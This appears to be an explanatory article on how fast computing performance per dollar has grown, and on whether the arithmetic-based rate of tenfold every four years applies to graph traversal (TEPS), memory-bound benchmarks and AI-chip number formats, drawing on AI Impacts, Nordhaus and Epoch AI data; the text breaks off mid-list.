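# Does the tenfold-every-four-years growth in computing per dollar apply to other measures of performance?

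## The measures and the question

In computing, price-performance is the amount of performance a dollar buys. Researchers have mostly tracked it by counting arithmetic operations or processor instructions. By that count, it grew about tenfold every four years over the quarter century to 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence (AI), used this rate to estimate when a machine of a given power would become affordable, as other forecasters have.

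Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to fetch numbers from memory and pass them between processors. Price records for some of these abilities go back only a few years, so forecasters have sometimes used the growth rate for arithmetic instead. Whether they can safely do so depends first on what each measure counts.

### What the measures count

Floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) measure how fast a machine does arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, a petaflop a thousand trillion and an exaflop a million trillion. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their FLOPS on Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that has the machine solve a very large set of linear equations. The Chinese machine LineShine led the list in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese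 supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) are an older measure of general processor speed. An instruction is any basic step a processor takes, such as adding two whole numbers, copying a value or jumping to another place in the program. One processor may need three instructions for what another does in one, so MIPS figures compare different designs only roughly. But MIPS also cover old machines that had no floating-point circuits.

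Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. Chip specifications list it separately from arithmetic speed, and the two can be badly mismatched. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports a quoted speed of 60.3 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers for the processor in LineShine. A 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so a program that needed a new number from memory for every operation would need about 482 trillion bytes per second to keep that processor busy. That is far more than the memory chips attached to a conventional processor can deliver.

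Linpack avoids this problem because it reuses its data. Solving *n* equations in *n* unknowns takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations on *n*² numbers. With a million equations, that is roughly 670,000 operations per number, so the processor can do a lot of work on each block of data before it needs the next. Many other programs can't reuse their data this much.

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) come from a benchmark at the opposite extreme. A graph, in this sense, is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), like people joined by friendships. The machine runs a breadth-first search: it starts at one vertex, finds all its neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on until it has reached everything connected to the start. Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, set out the rules and modelled the unit on FLOPS. If the search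 covers *m* edges in *t* seconds, then

TEPS = *m* / *t*.

The testers repeat the search from 64 random starting points. The search involves almost no arithmetic, but it is hard because where the machine must look next depends on the data it has just fetched. The rules also require a random shuffle of the vertices and edges, which scatters neighbours across the memory. The Graph500 list ranks machines by the result, usually in billions of traversed edges per second (GTEPS).

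The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran the search on a graph of 2⁴³ vertices, about 8.8 trillion, with 16 times as many edges. At its score of 204,068 GTEPS, it searches the whole graph in about 0.7 seconds. NVIDIA, whose chips later took first place with 410,000 GTEPS, attributes a high score to fast connections between processors, ample memory bandwidth and software that exploits both. Although this is a vendor's account of its own success, the point about software matters because it means a TEPS score can rise with no change in the hardware.

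### How one machine can be strong and weak at once

A third supercomputer benchmark, HPCG, falls between Linpack and Graph500. Like Linpack, it solves equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero, so the machine does little arithmetic on each number it reads and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The table below compares three machines. The Linpack and HPCG scores come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and the traversal scores come from the June 2025 Graph 500 list.

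| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | Graph500 (GTEPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 | 204,068 |
| Frontier (United States) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 29,655 |
| Aurora (United States) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 69,373 |

Frontier is three times as fast as Fugaku at arithmetic, but Fugaku is almost seven times as fast at traversing graphs. Fugaku delivers about 0.46 GTEPS per Linpack teraflop and Frontier about 0.02, a more than twentyfold difference between machines built about a year apart. In June 2025, Fugaku ranked first in the world on Graph500, second on HPCG and seventh on the TOP500, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025).

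Machines with similar arithmetic speeds can also perform very differently on other tests. The Swiss machine Alps nearly matches Fugaku on Linpack, with 435 petaflops, but reaches only 3.7 petaflops on HPCG, compared with Fugaku's 16.0. The balance between memory and arithmetic explains much of the difference. On HPCG, Fugaku reaches 3.0% of its theoretical peak, Frontier 0.7% and Aurora 0.3%, so all three leave most of their arithmetic circuits idle.

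Dividing the benchmarks into "arithmetic" and "data movement" is too simple. HPCG and Graph500 both depend on moving data, yet Frontier scores two and a half times as high as Aurora on HPCG and less than half as high on Graph500. HPCG depends mainly on the memory attached to each processor, while searching a graph spread over thousands of processors also depends on the network between them. Graph500 entries also differ in their software and the size of the graph, so the scores reflect the operators' effort as well as the machine.

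### Purchase price and hourly cost

There are two common ways to calculate performance per dollar. The simpler is to divide performance by the purchase price. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the FLOPS of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, by their inflation-adjusted launch price.

The alternative is to ask what it costs to keep a certain performance running for an hour. Cloud companies quote such a price directly. For a machine that somebody owns, the analyst has to spread the purchase over its working life. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* did so for Sequoia, an American supercomputer that cost about $250 million and scored 23,751 GTEPS:

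- Five years contain about 43,830 hours, so the hardware costs $250 million / 43,830, or $5,704 an hour.
- The machine draws 7,890 kilowatts. At a cheap industrial rate of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $394.50 an hour.
- The total, about $6,098 an hour, divided by 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 for one GTEPS for one hour.

The same machine costs about $11,000 per GTEPS to buy. A budget of one dollar an hour pays for nearly four GTEPS. AI Impacts left out staff, buildings and software, for which it found no figures it trusted.

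Price-performance grows at the same rate by either method if the machine's working life and electricity's share of the total cost stay the same, but the rates differ if either changes. For example, keeping a machine for six years instead of five cuts the hourly hardware cost by a sixth without changing the purchase price.

Whichever price the analyst uses, it covers everything the machine can do. A buyer of Sequoia gets both its FLOPS and its TEPS, so AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* warns against adding the cost of one to the cost of the other.

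### Converting growth rates

Writers on this subject give growth in three forms: years per tenfold, per cent per year and doubling time. All describe the same curve. If a quantity grows tenfold every *T* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 10^(*t*/*T*). Setting *t* to one year gives the annual growth, and solving for a factor of two gives the doubling time:

annual growth = 10^(1/*T*) − 1

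doubling time = *T* × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 *T*

| Years per tenfold (*T*) | Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 1.2 years | 316-fold |
| 5 | 58% | 1.5 years | 100-fold |
| 7.7 | 35% | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| 12 | 21% | 3.6 years | 7-fold |

Besides the four-year figure, AI Impacts gave five years per tenfold for MIPS per dollar since the 1940s and 7.7 years for FLOPS per dollar over the same period. For the most recent six to eight years it gave 10 to 16 years per tenfold, a range that includes the figure in the last row. The last column matters most because differences between these rates compound. After a decade, tenfold growth every four years produces 16 times as large an increase as tenfold growth every 7.7 years.

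An annual growth rate *g* gives a tenfold gain every *T* = 1 / log₁₀(1 + *g*) years. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar of purchase price rose by about 49% a year from 2023 through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is a tenfold gain every 5.8 years, with an interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

### Why forecasters wanted to transfer the rate

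The long trend in arithmetic per dollar appeals to forecasters because it has been fairly regular. AI Impacts observed that they often use it to estimate when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap. The usual method is to estimate how much computing a human brain does, find the current price of hardware that can do as much, and project that price forward along the trend.

The estimate for the brain is the weak point, because nobody knows which processes in a neuron should count as operations. AI Impacts used a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOPS. At 2015 prices, hardware to match cost between $100,000 and $30,000 trillion.

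The brain's communication seemed easier to estimate than its arithmetic, because neurons send signals over long distances as spikes, which scientists can count. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treated the brain as a graph, with neurons as vertices and synapses, the junctions between them, as edges. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average number of spikes per second gave 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The top of that range is about 36 times the bottom, while the range for arithmetic spans a factor of about 300 billion. The narrower range may overstate the estimate's precision, since the method ignores whatever passes inside a neuron and assumes that one spike across a synapse is worth about one traversed edge.

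AI Impacts also had reason to think that communication might matter more than arithmetic. As a computer grows, the number of connections its processors need to communicate quickly rises faster than the number of processors. If every processor had a direct line to every other, ten processors would need 45 lines and a hundred would need 4,950. The brain also seems to use much of its mass and energy to carry signals. If communication is the limit on a brain-sized machine, a forecast based on FLOPS alone could give a date that is far too early.

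At $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, matching the brain's communication performance cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. AI Impacts wanted to estimate when that would fall to $100 an hour, roughly the wage of a well-paid person, but it had no way to measure how fast TEPS per dollar was growing. The Graph500 list had begun only in 2010, and its early scores rose partly because operators were testing existing machines for the first time. AI Impacts therefore used the growth rate for FLOPS per dollar, which was tenfold every four years.

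That choice made a large difference to the timing. The cost had to fall by a factor of between 47 and 1,700, which would take about 7 to 13 years at four years per tenfold fall, but 20 to 39 years at twelve.

### The question in two parts

A forecast of this kind depends on two claims, either of which could be false without the other. The first is that arithmetic per dollar grows tenfold every four years, in the period and at the kind of price that the forecast concerns. The second is that the new measure, such as TEPS or memory bandwidth, grows as fast per dollar as arithmetic does. Better data on FLOPS prices can't settle the second claim, because a manufacturer can add arithmetic circuits to a chip without speeding up its memory or network to match.

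A hypothetical example shows how the errors combine. Suppose a forecaster uses the four-year rate and expects TEPS per dollar to grow 316-fold in ten years. Arithmetic per dollar actually grows tenfold every 7.7 years, or 20-fold over the decade, and the TEPS a machine delivers per unit of arithmetic fall by half. TEPS per dollar then grow only tenfold, so the forecast is about 32 times too high. Using the wrong rate for arithmetic contributes a factor of 16, and assuming that TEPS grow as fast as arithmetic contributes a factor of two.

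## Estimating the long-run growth of operations per dollar

In March 2015, AI Impacts compared four older collections of computer prices and arrived at the rate of tenfold every four years. The compilers had counted different kinds of operation, covered different years and defined cost differently. The best documented of the four is by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, who revised it several times between 2001 and 2007.

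### From adding machines to personal computers

Nordhaus wanted to know how much cheaper calculation had become since clerks did it by hand. In an early draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found usable prices and speeds for 107 devices and calculated that performance per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold every 5.3 years. His sample grew to 187 devices in 2002 and 253 in 2007.

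No single test suits both a mechanical adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. For the oldest devices he used the time they took to add two numbers. For many later ones he used a formula by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives it as

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

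The word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. The denominator is the average time per operation for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. Arithmetic speed affects the result much more than memory does. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles a machine's power, while doubling its memory adds only one to the numerator. For a machine with 32-bit words and a memory of 2²⁰, the numerator is 42, so doubling the memory raises the power by about 2%.

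For machines from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which gives memory much more weight and includes input and output time. For recent computers he used benchmark programs, whose tasks range from chess to fluid dynamics. His unit therefore mixes arithmetic with memory size and general program speed. AI Impacts worked from a 2001 version in which Nordhaus called this unit a "standard operation" and treated a million standard operations per second as roughly one MIPS.

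His prices are closer to an hourly cost than to a purchase price. He spread the cost of each machine over its use, assuming 2,000 hours a year, 10% real interest and 10% annual depreciation, and added the cost of operating it. Including operating costs affects the growth rate. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) lists both the hardware cost and the total cost for each machine. Between the IBM PC of 1981 and a Dell desktop of 2002, the hardware cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about 78,000, but the total cost fell by a factor of only 36,000. Those two machines alone give a tenfold improvement every 4.3 years for hardware cost and every 4.6 years for total cost.

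Nordhaus switched to logarithmic rates in the 2007 article, which makes its estimate of 45% annual growth since 1945 look lower than the earlier one. Logarithmic rates are smaller than ordinary annual rates when growth is fast. A logarithmic rate *r* corresponds to annual growth of e^*r* − 1, so 45% is 57% in ordinary terms, or tenfold every 5.1 years. The table below gives both versions' estimates as ordinary rates.

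| 2002 draft | Annual growth | Years per tenfold | 2007 article | Annual growth | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 67% | 4.5 | 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 59% | 5.0 | 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1960–1970 | 30% | 8.7 | 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 |
| 1970–1980 | 29% | 9.1 | 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 |
| 1980–1990 | 70% | 4.3 | 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 |
| 1990–2001 | 80% | 3.9 | 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 |

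Growth was far from steady. The draft and the article both show slow growth followed by fast growth, but the slow period spans the 1960s and 1970s in the draft and falls mainly between 1975 and 1985 in the article. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown happened or why. Tenfold growth every four years fits only the period after about 1980. For 1990 to 2002 alone, his regression gives a logarithmic growth rate of 57.5% per year, or almost exactly tenfold every four years.

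The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. The cost of calculation fell very slowly before the Second World War, and Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944. A "long-run" rate of about five years per tenfold increase is therefore an average over the electronic age only.

### How well the index tracks real work

Joining measures end to end could introduce errors that build up over the decades. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Applying Moravec's formula to those times gives an estimate that the computer is 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion times using the joined index. The two estimates are close for such a large range, although the check covers only addition and multiplication.

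Nordhaus's index matched the performance of ordinary software less closely. WorldBench, a test published by the magazine *PC World*, times programs that people use in offices and at home. From 1992 to 2002, WorldBench performance per dollar grew by 68% a year, while computing power per dollar in the index grew by 86%. Over ten years, those rates give 180-fold and 490-fold gains, so the index would have overestimated the gain in WorldBench performance per dollar by a factor of 2.7. Some of the gap may come from the choice of computers, since the two samples contained different machines.

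Official statistics give an even slower rate. Relative to other prices, the US government's price index for personal computers fell by 29% a year in logarithmic terms between 1990 and 2004, or tenfold every eight years. One reason is that government statisticians estimated the value of components, such as memory and disks, instead of measuring performance directly. Another is that buyers pay for much besides computation. In late 2005, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809.

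Nordhaus's index uses the price of the whole computer, so it may understate how fast computation became cheaper. To estimate this effect, he assumed that computation made up all of a computer's value in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005. Excluding the other components would raise the logarithmic growth rate from 45% to 48% a year, shortening the time for a tenfold increase from 5.1 years to 4.8. The correction is small because a fourfold change is small compared with the total growth over four decades.

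### Instructions and floating-point operations

Nordhaus's unit combines floating-point arithmetic with other processing, so it can't show whether the two became cheaper at the same rate. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated their growth rates separately in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They used processor prices compiled by John McCallum, which they adjusted to 2007 dollars. According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and that FLOPS per dollar, measured on Linpack, grew tenfold every 7.7 years.

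Bootstrapping, which refits the trend to many random samples drawn from the original data, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for a tenfold increase in MIPS per dollar and 6.5 to 9.2 years for FLOPS per dollar. Because the intervals do not overlap, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation among the machines. Over 60 years, the central rates would multiply MIPS per dollar by about 50 billion and FLOPS per dollar by about 60 million, a gap of more than 800-fold.

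This does not prove that the two kinds of performance grew at different rates on the same machines. Bootstrapping measures how much a result depends on which entries are in the sample, but it can't correct for differences in the kinds of machine or the years that each series covers. However, Sandberg and Bostrom also compared the two measures directly and found a difference in the same direction, with FLOPS rising slightly more slowly than MIPS.

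They saw growth in MIPS per dollar slow in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by growth of tenfold every 3.5 years in the most recent part of their data. This roughly matches Nordhaus's timing. They gave no estimate for recent growth in FLOPS per dollar, and AI Impacts found no straightforward way to derive one from their data.

AI Impacts has sometimes converted explicitly between MIPS and FLOPS. To compare hardware prices with one of Moravec's graphs, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, converted his MIPS to FLOPS using Sandberg and Bostrom's relationship. Grace (2015) read the graph as predicting 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000, which she converted to about a million megaflops, or $1 per gigaflop (a billion FLOPS). Her own estimate was $3 per gigaflop. Readers can check that conversion and replace it with a better one. Averaging growth rates for MIPS and FLOPS involves a similar step, but without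 a stated conversion.

### Two series that reach the 2010s

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006, and the version that AI Impacts used stops in 2001. For later years, AI Impacts turned to two other collections. One, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, extended an older series of MIPS per dollar to 2014. In their data, performance per dollar rose by 14.2 powers of ten over 74 years, or tenfold every 5.2 years. Between 2000 and 2014 it rose by 3.5 powers of ten, or tenfold every four years.

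That later figure depends on the values at the two ends of the period, and AI Impacts observed that the data seem to decline sharply in the last few years. The data also appear to cover only central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, although buyers could by then get cheaper arithmetic from GPUs. AI Impacts noted that the underlying data were no longer available, so readers could not easily check either point.

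The other collection was a Wikipedia table of the cost of a gigaflop in different years. In the March 2015 version, the cost fell by 14 powers of ten in 54 years, or tenfold every 3.9 years. Since 1997 it had fallen by 5.7 powers of ten in 18 years, or tenfold every 3.2 years.

Unlike the other series, the table lists the cheapest hardware that could in theory reach a gigaflop. Sandberg and Bostrom instead fitted a trend through many machines using measured Linpack speeds. For years when no single computer was fast enough, the table's editors added up the price of enough machines to reach a gigaflop. In later years the entries move from CPUs to GPUs, so the series combines cheaper arithmetic with a change in the kind of chip. It also uses theoretical speeds that real programs seldom reach.

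AI Impacts called the table "dubious". Many entries had no proper citation, and in half an hour of searching AI Impacts found no support for the 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of the lowest prices it had found elsewhere. Raising that price by a factor of ten lengthens the time for tenfold growth since 1997 from 3.2 to 3.8 years, but the 54-year figure only from 3.9 to 4.2 years. A separate weakness of the 54-year figure is that the table has only two entries from before 1990.

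### Where the data came from

The similar results of the four sources are weaker evidence than they would be if the data had been gathered separately, because several of the sources share data. Moravec collected the speeds and prices of computers for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and updated the list for later work, including *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which forecast that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. Nordhaus took much of his data from this list, as did Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, whose series Muehlhauser and Rieber extended.

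Nordhaus complained that Moravec had documented little of his data and that some of it was wrong. He tried to check what he used, and his assistant Eric Weese went back to original sources for many early machines. But in the appendix to the 2002 draft, 38 of the 50 machines listed from the 1990s still have performance figures taken unchanged from Moravec. The price of the Harvard Mark II, a 1948 machine, is marked "highly suspect" in a note because Moravec was the source.

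The same appendix shows that Nordhaus used McCallum's performance figures for seven machines from the 1990s, including every one from 1998 and 1999. In the 2007 article, he relied on McCallum for performance data up to 2003. Sandberg and Bostrom also used McCallum's list, which partly explains why they and Nordhaus agree about fast recent growth. AI Impacts suspected a link but described Sandberg and Bostrom's data as more independent, because McCallum did not seem to have drawn on Moravec directly.

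Errors in the shared data matter less over longer periods. Nordhaus found that estimates for early machines could differ by a factor of three. If performance per dollar grows tenfold every five years, it rises by 12 powers of ten over 60 years, and an error of that size at one end would change the estimated time per tenfold only to 4.8 or 5.2 years. Over ten years of tenfold growth every four years, the same error would change the estimate to 3.4 or 4.9 years. An error that affects every machine by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. AI Impacts noticed that the vertical scale on one of Nordhaus's graphs was off by about seven powers of ten, but mislabelling the axis doesn't change the slope.

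Later researchers have reused these collections. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* draws on Koh and Magee's data and corrects their figures for a 2001 AlphaServer; Magee confirmed the error. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in a paper on the price of computation, thank Nordhaus for sharing his data workbook. Reuse helps researchers find such mistakes, but a new study built on an old list does not independently measure the years both cover.

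### How AI Impacts combined the estimates

The table below sets out the evidence that AI Impacts had in 2015, with each growth rate converted to years per tenfold.

| Source | What it counts | Long run | Years per tenfold | Later period | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, as cited by AI Impacts | Mixed operations | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | 1980–2001 | 3.9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | Since the 1940s | 5.6 | Latest part of data | 3.5 |
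| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS on Linpack | Since the 1940s | 7.7 | No estimate | – |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 2000–2014 | 4.0 |
| Wikipedia | Theoretical peak FLOPS | 1961–2015 | 3.9 | 1997–2015 | 3.2 |

AI Impacts compared the published rates rather than merging the data or fitting a new trend. It judged that the recent rates lay between 3.5 and 4 years per tenfold increase, and rounded to four. The Wikipedia rate since 1997 falls slightly outside that range, so AI Impacts may have had the table's rate over 54 years in mind.

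The three long-run estimates for MIPS range from 5.2 to 5.6 years per tenfold increase, if Nordhaus's unit counts as MIPS, so choosing a figure was easy. For FLOPS, AI Impacts had to choose between 3.9 and 7.7 years. Over 54 years, the faster rate multiplies performance per dollar by 10¹⁴ and the slower one by 10⁷, so they can't both describe the same trend. AI Impacts preferred 7.7 years because Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds of entries from before 1990, while Wikipedia had two.

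The table's numbers support that choice. They show prices falling tenfold every 4.3 years between 1961 and 1997, before GPUs became important. Most of the gap between Wikipedia's much faster rate and the 7.7-year estimate therefore comes from years for which the table has very little data, not from cheap GPUs. However, the 7.7-year estimate comes from a single study of one price collection, and AI Impacts acknowledged that it had too little data on FLOPS to check it.

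The four-year figure applies to a shorter period, roughly 1990 to 2015, and none of the sources covers all of that period well. The version of Nordhaus's work that AI Impacts used ends in 2001, and Sandberg and Bostrom's data end by 2002. Muehlhauser and Rieber's later estimate begins in 2000. Wikipedia's table covers the whole period but has few entries before 1997. The figure is therefore an average pieced together from sources that cover overlapping parts of the period, and growth near the end was slower on some measures.

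The rate also combines different measures. AI Impacts described it as applying to "FLOPS or MIPS", but the only recent estimate for FLOPS came from the Wikipedia table that AI Impacts distrusted. The better evidence for tenfold growth every four years was for MIPS and Nordhaus's mixed operations. A forecaster who applies the rate to floating-point arithmetic has to assume that FLOPS per dollar grew as fast as those measures.

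That assumption is reasonable for the recent period, because faster processor clocks and smaller transistors speed up both kinds of work and the recent rates are fairly similar. But over 25 years, tenfold growth every 3.2 years would yield about 36 times as large a gain as tenfold growth every four. Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run results also show MIPS and FLOPS growing at clearly different rates. AI Impacts' use of the four-year figure for TEPS was therefore a second extrapolation, after an earlier one from instructions and mixed operations to floating-point arithmetic.

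## Choosing the period, number format and price

AI Impacts (2017) checked whether computing was still getting ten times cheaper every four years and found much slower progress. It gathered launch prices and theoretical peak speeds for GPUs and similar processors, mostly from Wikipedia, and tracked the best performance per dollar available at each date. For 32-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar had grown at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

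Growth was also slow in a second source, the company Passmark's ranking of graphics cards by their score on its own benchmark per dollar of current price. AI Impacts reconstructed the ranking's history from archived copies. It tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the very best entries were erratic, and found that it grew tenfold every 12 years. Passmark's prices include later discounts, so the use of launch prices can't be the only reason for the slow growth.

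Grace (2017) tentatively reported a slowdown in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*. Recent hardware often looked much cheaper than the older trend predicted, which is hard to reconcile with slower growth. Grace suspected that the mismatch came from poor conversions between measures, undetected errors or a burst of fast growth missing from the data. Neither series slowed between 2011 and 2017, so any slowdown happened before 2011.

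### Estimates since 2010

In larger samples, performance per dollar has mostly grown tenfold every four to twelve years. In 2022, Epoch AI merged two price lists into a set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit performance per dollar grew tenfold every 8.2 years. It left out older GPUs, partly because it could not verify their speeds. It also tabulated earlier estimates, including Asya Bergal's from 2019 and the Median Group's from 2018. The latter, tenfold every five years, is unusually fast for 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI found problems in the Median Group's study, which the group later corrected.

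In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew tenfold about every seven years for chips used in machine learning. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gave a slower rate for leading data-centre chips, equivalent to tenfold every 8.8 years. The newest estimate, also from Epoch AI, is 5.8 years for the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025.

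| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Price | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs | 32-bit peak | Launch | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs on Passmark | Benchmark score | Current at each date | 12 |
| Bergal, 2019 | Best-value GPUs | 32-bit peak | Purchase | 14.7 |
| Bergal, 2019 | Best-value GPUs | 16-bit peak | Purchase | 10.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | Purchase | 8.2 (7.5–9.0) |
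| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit peak | Purchase | 9.8 (8.5–11.7) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit peak | Purchase | 6.9 (5.1–10.4) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs | 16-bit peak | Purchase | 7.6 (5.6–12.0) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | 32-bit peak | Launch or cloud, in real terms | 7 (5–9) |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak performance | Share of server, in real terms | 8.8 |
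| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | Paid, or production cost, in real terms | 5.8 (4.5–7.5) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for the 2022 estimates and 90% intervals for the 2023 and 2026 estimates. Even the fast end of each interval is slower than tenfold growth every four years.

The 2026 figure covers only three years. For the period since the early 2010s, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or tenfold every 8.3 years. Over a decade, that rate yields a 16-fold gain, while tenfold every 5.8 years yields a 53-fold gain.

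### Which chips, and at what price

Some of the spread in the table comes from the choice of chips. In the 2022 data, GPUs used in machine learning improved faster than GPUs in general, but Epoch AI suspected that laboratories were buying better chips as their budgets grew. That would raise the rate for their chips even if the hardware on the market was improving no faster than before. The difference was also too small to rule out chance. Epoch preferred the rate for all 470 GPUs.

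The 2026 estimate deliberately includes changes in what people buy. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of every chip sold and divides the total by what buyers spent. This average rises when spending moves to chips with more performance per dollar, and most of the growth in these data came from such shifts. Epoch keeps a single price for nearly every model, so an individual chip's performance per dollar hardly changes. The average rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation replaced the older Hopper chips.

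Three years of data with one big change of generation are a weak basis for a long forecast. The estimated rate is also sensitive to the method. Performance per dollar rose from 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. Those two endpoints alone give growth of about 40% a year, or tenfold every 6.9 years, instead of the fitted 5.8.

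The price can also mean several things. For chips from NVIDIA and AMD, Epoch AI uses reported sale prices, which include the designer's profit. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturers. That makes their chips look cheap. Google's TPU v6e scores 2.5 times as high per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. But the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending in late 2025, and leaving them out would lower that quarter's average by about 6%.

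Rahman's estimate instead includes the equipment around the chip. According to Epoch AI's account of the method, its price per GPU is the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server divided by eight. This is closer to the cost of a working system, since a buyer needs the rest of the server, but the rate then also reflects the prices of processors and network equipment.

Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Without it, growth in the 2026 estimate falls from 49% to 45% a year, which lengthens the time for a tenfold increase from 5.8 to 6.2 years. The choice of price index matters more in principle, because adjusting by an index of computer prices would cancel out much of the fall in the price of computing. Our World in Data chose US consumer prices because they show what else the same money could have bought.

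### One line of chips in four number formats

Most of the estimates in the table count 32-bit operations, but AI developers have moved to shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers takes up about a fifth of the area of a 64-bit one, and going from 32 to 16 bits saves a similar proportion. Shorter numbers also need less memory and data traffic. Chip designers have added circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply blocks of these numbers at once. Epoch AI found that machine-learning chips ran on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress.

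The next table shows tensor-core speed per dollar for NVIDIA's main line of data-centre chips, from the H100 of 2022 to two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the GB300. Epoch AI puts the H100's 2025 price at $26,000. Epoch's performance scores imply prices of about $37,000 for the GB200 and $42,000 for the GB300.

| Trillion operations per second per $1,000 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
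| 64-bit | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit | 38 | 68 | 60 |
| 8-bit | 76 | 135 | 119 |
| 4-bit | – | 270 | 357 |

The GB300 is a better buy than the GB200 only at 4 bits. NVIDIA raised the 4-bit speed from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations per second, left the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds about where they were and removed nearly all the 64-bit capacity. According to the hardware seller Exxact, NVIDIA sacrificed 64-bit capacity to make the shorter formats faster because training AI doesn't require 64-bit precision. A laboratory that simulates the climate or nuclear reactions in 64-bit arithmetic would get far less for its money from the GB300.

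Graphics cards had shown the same pattern earlier. In its 2017 data, AI Impacts found that their 64-bit performance per dollar had become markedly worse over five years. Some processors were up to 32 times slower at 64 bits than at 32 bits. AI Impacts excluded these data because manufacturers were no longer trying to improve 64-bit speed. Excluding them makes sense for a forecast about AI, but not for one about scientific computing.

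64-bit speed rises again with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA lists 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second for Rubin, about 25 times as many as for the GB300. It also lists 200 trillion for matrix multiplication by emulation, in which the chip builds up a 64-bit result from many operations on shorter numbers. The other formats improve unevenly. According to NVIDIA's specifications, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 at 8 bits and 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

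The choice of format changes the growth rate even when the chips and prices stay the same. Between the H100 of early 2023 and the GB300 of spring 2025, Epoch AI's prices give the following results:

- At a fixed 8 or 16 bits, performance per dollar rose 1.9-fold, or tenfold every 8 years.
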